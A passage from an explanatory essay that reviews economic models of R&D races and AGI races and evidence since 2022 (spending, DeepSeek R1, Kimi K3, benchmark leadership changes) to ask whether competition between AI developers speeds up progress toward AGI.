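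Copying also speeds up research directly, because a lab that learns what worked elsewhere doesn't need to spend months finding out. A leak can therefore speed up current research while weakening the incentive to fund future research.

A company without rivals has a different reason to go slowly, which Gilbert calls the replacement effect. Suppose it earns 10 a year from its current product and could earn 15 from a better one that makes the old one obsolete. It gains only 5 by developing the better product, while a newcomer would gain all 15.

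The threat of a newcomer can reverse this. If the company would earn only 3 after losing to a newcomer, winning is worth 12. If the innovation is smaller and leaves the old product in use, the company may even have more to gain than the newcomer, because winning preserves its monopoly. A sole developer could therefore move slowly while it felt safe and speed up sharply once a credible rival appeared.

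### How far apart the rivals are

Doraszelski (2003) points out that past research has no effect on current effort in the models of Loury and of Lee and Wilde. In those models, a firm that has worked for ten years is in the same position as one that has just started. AI developers are clearly different, since they build each model with code, data and experience from the last.

When experience matters a lot and luck matters little, a follower that is too far behind has no hope of winning and may drop out. Gilbert explains that the leader can then carry on as if it were alone, and that new competitors don't change its pace if they start far enough back. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* shows that competition can become vigorous again if a follower can jump ahead. A new training method that made the leader's experience less valuable would give trailing AI developers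 that chance.

Rivals should therefore affect the leader most when they are close behind. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) reports that in earlier models, firms are most willing to increase their research when the race is tight. But in Doraszelski's simulations, a leader with a large stock of knowledge may cut its spending and rely on what it already knows, while a follower spends more to catch up.

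The distance between firms also helps explain the best-known empirical result on competition and innovation. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) found that innovation rises with competition up to a point and then falls, a pattern economists call the inverted U. They studied 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how low profit margins were.

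Innovation peaked at a margin of about 5%, close to the median industry's. On the curve Aghion and colleagues fitted, an industry with a 10% margin produces about 36% less innovation than one at the peak. Competition and innovation can each affect the other, so they also used privatisations, European trade reforms and competition rulings as outside causes of changes in competition, and still found an inverted U.

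Their explanation is that two firms with equally good technology earn little while they compete on price. Fiercer competition makes getting ahead more valuable, so both innovate more. A firm that is behind can only hope to catch up, and fiercer competition reduces what it would earn by doing so. As competition increases, more industries consist of a leader and a firm that is behind, so the weaker incentive for firms that are behind eventually outweighs the stronger incentive for evenly matched firms.

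AI developers are hard to place on this curve because a company that spends more on research than it earns has a negative margin, which would count as extremely fierce competition even if the company could charge customers whatever it liked. The explanation for the curve is more useful here. More competition should speed developers up if they are nearly level, but it may discourage those behind if one is far ahead.

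### When competition makes capability less profitable

Gui and Dai (2026) found in *Power Couple?* that competition between two AI developers can lower the private return to extra capability. In their model, which is mainly about energy use, a developer chooses a capability level between 0 and 1, where 1 is the best that current methods allow. Both customers' willingness to pay and the developer's energy use rise with capability. In the version that uses US data, stopping 10% short of the maximum reduces willingness to pay by 31% but energy use by only 23%, so a single developer has a strong reason to choose the maximum.

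When two developers share a market, each earns less from extra capability as both improve, so energy costs matter more. In Gui and Dai's numerical experiments with a medium-sized market, at least one developer uses no more energy than renewable sources can supply.

This effect is too weak to change the outcome when the market is large. With US data, both developers go to the maximum anyway once the market is worth more than about $170 billion. Gui and Dai consider that plausible, since US investment in AI was about $286 billion in 2025. Their estimate of how fast willingness to pay rises is uncertain because it uses only three yearly observations for each region. The model covers a single period, so it can't give a date for AGI, but it suggests that competition would be more likely to slow progress if AI revenue were disappointing.

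### Less testing and earlier release

Competition may also change how developers divide their time and compute. For example, a developer that needs nine months to build each model and three months to test it would finish one model a year if it waited for the test results before starting the next. Cutting the tests to one month would bring the fifth model forward by ten months.

But a developer in a hurry would probably start building the next model while it tests the last one. Cutting the tests would then bring each release forward by two months without changing when the developer finishes building any of the models. An earlier release date is therefore weak evidence that AGI will come earlier. Releasing sooner can still speed up later research, because it brings in revenue and shows rivals what is possible, but serving the new customers also uses up compute.

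Moving safety compute to capability research would probably bring AGI only slightly closer. If a developer spends 5% of its research budget on safety and moves all of it, its capability budget rises by about 5%. If research speed grows with the square root of that budget, it rises by 2.6%, which would bring AGI forward by about three months if it was ten years away. The developer could save much more time by skipping a long pause over a model that seemed dangerous. However, less safety work also makes a serious accident more likely, and governments might respond by restricting development.

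### Which facts would decide the answer

Whether competition speeds AGI up or slows it down depends most on how much more research companies do because they have rivals. The table shows how fast the frontier moves with the three labs from earlier, for different amounts of total spending and overlap. A single lab with a budget of 1 has a speed of 1.

| Total spending | None of the other labs' work is new and shared | A quarter is | Half is |
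|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |

In this example, competition can't slow the frontier if rivalry triples spending, however much the labs duplicate each other's work. If rivalry doubles spending, competition doesn't slow the frontier as long as at least 11% of the other labs' work is new and shared. The figures for a quarter and for a half are too high if returns diminish because the whole field is running out of good ideas. In that case, the amount of spending that rivalry adds matters even more.

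"Spending" here means the chips and researchers a company gets, rather than the dollars it pays. If companies bid more for chips and chipmakers respond mainly by raising prices, a tripled budget may buy little extra research. The number of chips AI companies receive is therefore better evidence than the amount they pay.

It would also help to know how long rivals take to reproduce a breakthrough, and whether they copy it or repeat the work. Competition would be more likely to speed AGI up if rivals caught up quickly without repeating much work, as long as the first company still earned enough to make the research worthwhile. The gap between the leader and its nearest rival matters too, because a tenth company that is three years behind probably adds little pressure.

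How much a single developer would have spent without competitors is the hardest thing to find out. If it already had a profitable product, it might develop AGI slowly, as the replacement effect implies. But its owners might want AGI for reasons other than profit and spend all the money they could raise.

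## How much does competition speed things up in economic models?

In patent-race models, a firm's worst outcome is losing the race. Models of a race to AGI add the danger that the winner builds an unsafe system and causes a catastrophe that hurts every developer, which gives companies a reason to go slowly as well as to hurry.

Only one of these models estimates the effect of competition in months. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three competing labs take 18 months to get from the Automated Coder to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a speed limit that binds all three. Both numbers depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. The other models help explain why rivals might hurry, but nobody can convert their speeds into dates.

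### Cutting safety to get ahead

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early and influential model, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, which is the chance that its AI won't cause a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI.

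The result depends on enmity, the model's term for how much a team minds losing to another team. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, while at 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses a similar set-up, gives two reasons why a firm might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster. Being first may bring only a small advantage, and a disaster could damage an economy that the firm cares about.

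Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can win by going just below *s* − *d*. A safe victory is worth 1, a disaster 0 and a safe defeat 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Overtaking is therefore worth about *s* − *d* to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*). The follower prefers to overtake if *s* is greater than *d* / *e*, so the leader sets *s* to *d* / *e*, or to full safety if *d* / *e* is above 1.

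With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. A team with no rival would choose full safety.

More teams usually means a smaller lead. If teams' capabilities are drawn uniformly at random from a fixed range, the gap between the best two teams is on average a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. With a smaller lead, the leader has to give up more safety to stay in front. Armstrong and his coauthors also found that teams take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are.

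In the example with an enmity of 1, competition raises the winner's score by 0.8, but that doesn't convert to a fixed number of months. In the model, teams can't become more capable by raising money or hiring people, so they can only go faster by being less careful. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) criticises the model for leaving out the incentives behind investment. The model can explain why rivals take risks, but not how much sooner AGI would arrive.

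### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes doom less likely but delays AGI's arrival. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed, which raises both total speed and the risk of doom.

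In Loury's patent race, a firm's chance of winning is its share of all firms' total speed, so speeding up raises that chance by a larger proportion when the firm has more rivals. If one of two equal firms speeds up by 1%, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 50.25%, a proportional gain of 0.5%. If one of ten equal firms does the same, its chance rises from 10% to 10.09%, a gain of 0.9%. A firm with no rivals gains nothing, since it was going to win anyway.

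Because the pool is fixed, competition can only add speed by taking resources from safety, which limits the effect. If a single firm would devote 80% of the pool to speed, competition can raise that to at most 100%, a 25% increase. If it would devote 95%, competition can add at most about 5%. The gains would be smaller if the firms duplicated each other's work.

In this model, giving each firm more resources, rather than adding firms, always brings the expected arrival forward. The effect on safety depends on the number of firms. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, extra resources may make development safer when there are few firms, because each then has enough to pursue both speed and safety. Beyond a critical market size, more resources make doom more likely.

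Above that critical size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it might as well try to win.

Suppose that for each of two firms, winning safely is worth 100 and doom costs 150, and that the chance of doom is 50% whoever wins. A firm that built AGI alone would expect to lose 25 (half of 100 minus half of 150), so neither firm would start. But if one firm is already racing, the other expects to lose 75 by staying out. Joining gives it a 50% chance of winning, and so a 25% chance of winning safely. That chance is worth 25, which reduces its expected loss to 50. Both firms therefore keep racing, although each would be better off if they both stopped.

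*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a model of when firms should invest and deploy. It uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which firms rush ahead despite expecting to lose money.

### Eighteen months or 69

Gan's model covers only the last stretch before AI surpasses human experts. Each of three labs chooses a constant share of its compute to devote to capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of all three. If they survive, one of them wins a commercial prize, and a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win it.

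#### How the research share determines the date

Research speed rises with the square root of the compute used for it. Each lab's compute doubles every six months whatever the lab does. If a lab keeps using the same share of its compute for research, compute growth alone doubles its research speed every year. AI also becomes ten times as good at research over the period, but this gain depends on how capable the AI is, not on the date.

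Every lab therefore needs the same total amount of research effort to finish. If *x* is the research share, effort in month *t* is proportional to √*x* × 2^(*t*/12), and the total by month *T* is proportional to √*x* × (2^(*T*/12) − 1). Gan assumes that a lab with a 50% share finishes in 18 months. Setting the two totals equal gives the arrival time for any other share:

T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(0.5 / x))

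The 1.83 is 2^(18/12) − 1. Halving the share to 25% gives 22.1 months, so doing half as much research delays arrival by only four months. A slower lab has more compute when it reaches each later stage, which makes up for much of the delay. If compute didn't grow, the same cut would delay arrival to 25.5 months.

Compute growth also explains why a lab has to cut its research share to about 0.06% to take 69 months. The formula and Gan's results both give this share. With constant compute, 3.4% would be enough. At 0.06%, nearly five years pass before a lab uses as much compute for research as a racing lab uses on its first day, so the common rule is close to a long pause.

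| Who chooses the research share | Share of compute | Months to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 |
| Three racing labs | 50% (assumed) | 18 (assumed) |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 |
| Three labs, each counting all the harm its own research does | 3.1% | 37 |
| Three labs, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 |

#### Why the labs hurry

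Labs go faster than the common rule for two reasons. Each lab counts the harm a catastrophe would do to itself but ignores the equal harm to its two rivals. Each also gains by taking the prize from the others, although this doesn't make the prize any bigger for the industry.

Gan measures a lab's impatience by how much safer a month's delay would have to make the industry before the lab accepted it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A racing lab waits another month only if that lowers cumulative hazard by at least:

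N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, and *κ* measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25%, a prize share of one half and a *κ* of 0.075, the total is about 8.3%. Of this, 0.25% is ordinary impatience, 0.5% comes from labs ignoring the harm to their rivals, and 7.5% comes from the prize. If the labs followed a common rule, only the 0.25% would remain.

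When the industry's chance of survival is 25%, a racing lab will delay another month only if doing so raises that chance to about 27%. Under the common rule, raising it to 25.06% is enough.

The prize accounts for most of the difference in time. Removing it lengthens the time from 18 months to 55, which is 72% of the way to 69. If labs already counted the harm to each other, removing the prize would lengthen the time from 37 months to 69, which is 63% of the whole difference. The order of these two changes matters much more for catastrophe risk, where the prize explains either 91% or 39% of the difference, depending on which change comes first.

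#### What Gan assumed

The 18 months is an assumption that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, along with the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. He also assumed that racing labs put 50% of their compute into research, and then chose the value of *κ* that produces that share. The model can therefore indicate how strong the contest must be if labs behave this way, but it isn't evidence that they do.

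With the value Gan chose for how much a head start matters, a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level. Nobody has measured how much a head start matters for AI companies. If it mattered half as much as Gan assumed, racing labs would take 29.4 months. If it mattered twice as much, they would put everything except safety compute into research and take 14.6 months.

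The 69 months depend on other assumptions, including a discount rate of 3% a year, which is low for a company. At 9%, the common rule would take 55 months. The 69 months also depend on compute doubling every six months even if labs do almost no research with it. Each lab's compute would then grow about 2,900-fold over that period. If it tripled every year, the rate Wiblin gave for the world's AI compute, it would grow about 550-fold.

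When the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of *κ* leads labs to choose a 50% share. The same total danger is then spread over fewer months, so a lab that slows down spends longer exposed to a higher monthly risk, and delay protects it less. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period range from 9 to 18 months, so some of its forecasters expect a period too short for his main calibration. If he keeps the original *κ* and shortens the full-speed period to nine months, racing labs put 95% of their compute into research and finish in seven months.

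The calibration also fails when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. Ordinary impatience and disregard for rivals' losses would then push labs past a 50% share even without a prize for being first. This is a serious limitation because, as Gan notes, surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%. Those researchers weren't estimating the risk of a full-speed race in particular, which Gan argues should be higher. At a 25% risk, the calibration works, but the common rule takes about 48 months instead of 69.

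Much of the 51-month difference therefore comes from the assumption that labs face great danger and know it. Someone who thinks AGI is fairly safe should expect labs to go fast with or without rivals, and competition to matter less in this final period. The model doesn't cover the years before the Automated Coder.

#### More labs, open research and one lab that slows down

In Gan's model, a single lab would behave as if it were under the common rule, because it has no rivals to harm or beat. Adding a second lab therefore has the largest effect, shortening the period from 69 months to 27.7. A third shortens it by almost ten more months, and a fourth by only about three. Each new lab brings its own full supply of compute, whereas the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model share a fixed pool.

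These results also assume that adding labs doesn't change the industry's total danger if every lab keeps the same research share. If each lab instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, the hazard reduction a lab requires to accept a month's delay falls from 8.3% with three labs to 8.0% with four. Each lab then does a little less research, so a fourth lab would delay AGI slightly. Total risk still rises because more labs could cause a catastrophe.

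If all three labs published their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the common rule's pace. No lab could get ahead, so none would win a prize for speed, and each lab's research would advance everyone's AI and expose everyone to the full danger. This resembles Reinganum's result that free imitation weakens the incentive to do research. Gan notes that real releases come late, that labs keep some findings private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. Each of these conditions would restore some of the reasons to hurry or add new ones.

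One lab that slows down alone achieves much less, though it could still make development noticeably safer. If it cuts its research share to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and by the arrival-time formula they reach AGI in 20 months instead of 18. The risk of catastrophe changes proportionally more, falling from 75% to 57%, mostly because the slow lab's own research adds almost no danger.

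### When rivals can respond to each other

In Gan's model, labs choose a research share once and keep to it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed whenever they like. A speed of 0 means pausing and 1 means racing. Safety improves at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, and pacing means advancing at that speed. There is no danger unless the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety, in which case a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time.

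A firm's profit grows at rate *α* as its own capability rises, and falls at rate *β* as its rival's does. If both firms start level with safety and the risk beyond it is a constant *λ*, the value of each strategy relative to current profit is:

Both pace forever: 1 / (r − g × (α − β))

Both race forever: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1, the discount rate *r* is 3 and safety improves at half of racing speed. With a risk of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing is worth 0.345. The risk level determines whether pacing or racing can last.

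| Risk beyond the safety line | In this example | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Low: below (1 − g) × (α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Intermediate | 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing or pacing |
| High: above (1 − g) × α | Above 1.0 | Only pacing |

At intermediate risk, both firms would be better off if both slowed down, but neither can bring this about alone. Suppose a firm with a small lead expects its rival to race whatever happens. Its payoff is 0.345 if it races from the start and 0.340 if it slows down until the rival catches up and then races. So it races, and the race continues because each firm expects the other to race.

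Faster progress on safety, higher risk and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. But when risk rises steadily as AI moves further beyond the safety line, firms can keep racing even if safety improves almost as fast as AI can.

Racing firms in this example advance twice as fast as pacing ones, but only because Fudenberg and Koh set safety's speed at one half. The model has no endpoint, so it can't be used to estimate when AGI will arrive.

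Fudenberg and Koh don't compare two firms with one, but their formulas allow a rough comparison. Suppose a lone firm's profit also grows at rate *α* with its own capability. At a risk of 0.9, racing is worth 0.526 to it and pacing 0.50, so it races, whereas two competing firms could pace. When two firms advance together, each one's progress cancels part of the other's gain, so going faster is worth less to them than to a lone firm. Gui and Dai's model has a similar effect. Competition could therefore slow development if customers pay firms for being better than the alternative and there is no large prize for finishing first.

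High risk stops the race in Fudenberg and Koh's model but not in the one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. This is because Fudenberg and Koh assume that only the most advanced AI creates danger, so a leader that slows down makes everyone safe until its rival catches up. In the other model, a firm that drops out is still exposed to whatever its rivals build. If several real AI companies are nearly level, they are probably closer to the second case, because no single company can make the industry safe by slowing down.

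#### Hidden progress

Because AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, Fudenberg and Koh also consider a version of their model in which firms see each other's progress only after a delay. In that version, a firm can stop pacing and build a lead before its rival notices.

In the example with a constant risk of 0.9, a firm gets 0.40 from pacing. If it breaks away, it gets 0.345 if its rival notices at once and races too, but 0.417 if the rival never notices. Pacing can therefore last only if the delay before the rival notices is short enough. When risk is low, pacing can't last however short the delay is, and when risk is high, it can last however long the delay is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator who tracks internal models could help by shortening the delay.

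Armstrong and his coauthors found that information has the opposite effect. Teams in their model choose only once, so a team that learns a rival is close behind can respond only by cutting its own safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond later, and the threat of a response discourages cheating. Openness is therefore more likely to slow a race if companies can see when a rival speeds up and react to it.

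### When countries race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon, at the research organisation RAND, model two countries such as the United States and China. Each chooses between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that reaches AGI first gets a benefit *A*, and the other gets a smaller benefit *B*. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance of being first falls from one half to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, even if the cautious country wins.

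A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*), at a cost of *c*. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3, so the gain is 12. If the cost is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, although each would be 10 better off if neither did.

If the cost is 15, two cautious countries have no reason to accelerate. But if both are already accelerating, neither has a reason to slow down alone, because it would lose 12 and still bear the cost of 15. They need to trust each other enough to slow down together, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasise ways to verify what the other country is doing.

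The gain from accelerating depends on whether the first country keeps its lead. RAND describes this as an open dispute in a separate report on the economics of AGI. If imitation raised the second country's benefit from 40 to 60, the gain from accelerating would fall from 12 to 8. With a cost of 10, accelerating would no longer be worthwhile, and the prisoner's dilemma would disappear.

In a longer version of the model, the countries choose again in each round until someone reaches AGI. The chance that someone reaches it is the same in every round, whatever the countries choose. If it is 10%, the average wait is ten rounds whether both countries accelerate or neither does. Accelerating therefore changes who is likely to win but not when AGI arrives, so the model can't be used to test whether a race between countries brings AGI forward. Abraham and colleagues list the fixed chance among the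 model's limitations. They also suggest that going faster could cause small accidents and a public backlash that slows development.

A government that expects AGI soon still has more reason to accelerate than one that expects it in decades. In the example with a cost of 10, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 2 when AGI arrives. Before then, each country earns something every round from ordinary AI progress. If each country keeps to one strategy and the chance of AGI is 10% a round, both stay cautious if caution earns at least 0.22 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, caution has to earn at least 2 more per round.

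### What none of the models measures

The recent models barely address how much rivalry increases research, which is the most important question. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues treat firms' resources as given. Gan lets compute grow at the same rate whatever the labs do, and Fudenberg and Koh's firms pay nothing for development. In these models, a rival can make a firm less cautious but can't help it raise another $10 billion. If competition attracts a lot of extra investment, the models underestimate how much it speeds up AGI. They could also overestimate the effect, because none of them includes the time labs waste repeating each other's work.

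| | What the models assume or find |
|---|---|
| They agree | A developer keeps the reward for being ahead but shares the cost of a catastrophe with its rivals |
| They agree | Rivals may take more risk than would be best for them as a group |
| They differ on extra firms | More total speed from a fixed pool (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues); faster or slightly slower, depending on how much danger each lab adds (Gan) |
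| They differ on high risk | It ends the race (Fudenberg and Koh); firms may race anyway (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*) |
| They differ on information about rivals | It increases risk-taking (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman); it helps firms sustain a slower pace (Fudenberg and Koh) |
| They differ on time saved | 51 months in the last stretch (Gan); none, by assumption (Abraham and colleagues); no calendar time in the others |
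| None estimates from data | How much a head start is worth, how likely a catastrophe is, how much safety work delays AGI, or how much extra money and compute rivalry attracts |

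## Has competition sped up AI progress since 2022?

Since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, AI companies have faced more serious rivals, spent far more, released models more often and improved them faster. Competition has very probably brought some releases forward and probably helped developers raise money for larger models. Its effect on the pace of research is much less certain, because customer demand, training methods, chips and government policy all changed over the same years, and there is no comparison case with only one AI developer.

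### Spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital expenditure (long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips) in 2026. That was 77% more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025, according to a count Tom's Hardware published after the companies' first-quarter earnings.

Executives have said they worry about investing too little. On an earnings call in July 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" for his company than the risk of overinvesting. He may have feared losing to rivals, but a company without rivals could have the same worry if it expected to run out of capacity.

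Customer demand could explain much of the recent spending. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's gross margin on serving its models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026. A price war would have pushed that margin down. The increase suggests that customers wanted more AI than the company could easily supply, and a developer with no competitors would also have wanted more chips to meet that demand.

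Demand is a weaker explanation for spending in 2023 and 2024, when revenue was much smaller. Wiblin recalls that AI was mostly a toy for him three or four years ago. Companies were investing for customers they hoped to have later. A company without rivals could have waited to see whether those customers appeared, but these companies risked losing them to each other.

But the best data on a single company show no obvious effect of competition on the growth of compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much compute OpenAI used for training and experiments from 2018 to 2025. It finds that this compute grew at a roughly constant rate, with no clear increase in the rate once the race after ChatGPT began in 2022. The estimate relies on guesses about which chips OpenAI used and how fully it used them, so it could miss a moderate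 change.

A constant growth rate also becomes harder to pay for. By Wiblin's figures, the price of compute has fallen by about 30% a year over the past ten years. At that rate, a developer that triples its compute every year has to multiply its budget by 2.1 every year, or by about 19 over four years. Investors might have refused to pay that much if they hadn't feared that a rival would get ahead. In that case, competition would have sped up AI progress by preventing a slowdown, even though the growth rate would look the same.

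### How Google and Meta reacted to falling behind

The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's managers had declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT came out. It could launch a product quickly because it already had large language models.

Google took much longer to build a better model. After ChatGPT's launch, it didn't have the highest-scoring model on the Epoch Capabilities Index until it released Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024, almost 18 months later, according to the scores in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

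Meta's experience is similar. In April 2025, its Llama 4 Maverick scored about 11 points lower than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. That summer, Meta hired researchers away from its rivals, some with very large pay packages. A year after Llama 4, Meta's new model, Muse Spark, was only about three points behind the leader in Epoch AI's later table. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own index of AI models, ranked Meta third among developers, behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

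Over that year Meta gained about 22 points while the best score rose by about 14, so Meta was improving faster than the leaders. This doesn't mean that Meta made the leaders improve any faster. Its gain came partly from hiring researchers away from them, and the leaders lost those researchers' work.

A little experimental evidence suggests that people hurry when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid better but riskier. Falling behind made participants more likely to choose the unsafe option. But the researchers built the trade-off between speed and safety into the game, so the experiment can't measure how much faster a real company could go.

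### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Two Chinese models gave American developers an unexpected competitor, and what happened after each release has been documented. One was R1, which the company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It was a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, and anyone could download it.

R1 was also cheap. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports a price of $2.19 per million output tokens (small pieces of text), compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. DeepSeek's figures imply that the main training runs cost less than $6 million, excluding earlier research, but later analyses questioned the company's cost claims.

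Sam Altman responded to R1 by saying on X that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, 11 days after R1, but it had shown the model in December and said then that it planned to launch it around the end of January. R1 therefore didn't cause OpenAI to develop o3-mini, and may not have changed the launch date either.

R1 is better evidence of how quickly rivals can catch up with a breakthrough. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, on 12 September 2024. Just over four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which scored higher on Epoch AI's index, and Anthropic and Google had reasoning models by the end of February. These companies may have been working on the idea before OpenAI's launch, so four months is not necessarily how long it took to copy.

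Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A few days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it on Artificial Analysis's index. Some commentators suspect that American companies keep trained models in reserve and release them when a rival advances. Taboga notes that the sequence fits this theory, but no public evidence confirms it. Anthropic could hardly have built Opus 5 in a few days, so Kimi K3 can at most have affected when Opus 5 was released.

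#### How investors reacted

Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank writing in a personal capacity, compared share prices around the two releases. The market fell by the same amount each time, but different companies lost the most.

| | DeepSeek R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
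| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI developer) | Not available | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI developer) | Not available | −35.1% |

Taboga's explanation is that R1 made investors think a company might be able to train a leading model for a few million dollars, in which case the industry would need fewer chips. Kimi K3 gave them no such reason to worry. Running it through Artificial Analysis's tests cost only 29% less than running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, and it produced text at about half the speed. Investors learned that one more company was selling good models at roughly the existing price. That was worst for Zhipu and MiniMax, which sold similar models and little else. Alibaba also has an AI lab, but it has a large shopping and cloud business as well.

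These price changes don't isolate the effect of the releases. Both came during earnings season, and the second also coincided with a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga warns that the releases' effect could even have been larger than the declines, because good news on the same days could have hidden part of it. He also had to choose which days to count, as R1 had been out for four days before prices moved much.

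Even a perfect estimate wouldn't show whether competition speeds up research, because share prices reflect expected profits. Zhipu's investors might have expected it to earn less and cut its research, or to spend more on research to keep up with Moonshot. Both would lower its profits, but they would have opposite effects on AI progress.

The later demand figures are more informative. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, so R1 did not lead to a collapse in chip sales. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models, weekly use rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% to 23%, but use of these models still grew almost fortyfold.

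A cheap rival could have slowed progress by taking the leaders' customers, leaving them less money for research. That didn't happen after R1, though the market was growing so fast that a serious loss of customers would have been hard to see. If the market had stopped growing, a fall in share from 64% to 23% would have cost the four companies almost two-thirds of their business.

### Seventeen changes at the top

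GPT-4 had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026. They held the lead for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 held it longest, for 98 days.

Epoch AI counted 17 changes in the leading model. Going by the scores and dates in its tables, about eight of them replaced one OpenAI model with another, and OpenAI led for roughly three-quarters of the period. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* therefore makes competition between companies sound fiercer than it was when it describes the lead as having "changed hands 17 times".

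Some changes in the lead are also too small to mean much. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. When Epoch AI next recalculated the index, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead by 0.3 points and Fable 5 had never led. Each score has an uncertainty range more than ten points wide. If Epoch AI counted only statistically significant changes, several leads would have lasted longer.

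Short leads aren't evidence of fast progress. The best score rose from about 126 to 161 over the 17 changes, or about two points per change. At 15 points a year, a two-point gain takes seven weeks. A single developer that released a slightly better model every seven weeks would produce the same median lead.

GPT-4's long lead is more interesting because it covers the first year after ChatGPT, when rivals were hurrying to catch up. The best score did not rise in that year. The Decoder suggests that GPT-4 was an outlier that took other companies a long time to match, and that competition has become much fiercer since they did. OpenAI retook the lead with a new version of GPT-4 only 40 days after Claude 3 Opus. We would expect this if a leader relaxes until a rival is close. However, the new version led by less than a point, and OpenAI may simply have been busy with other models.

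### Why progress sped up in 2024

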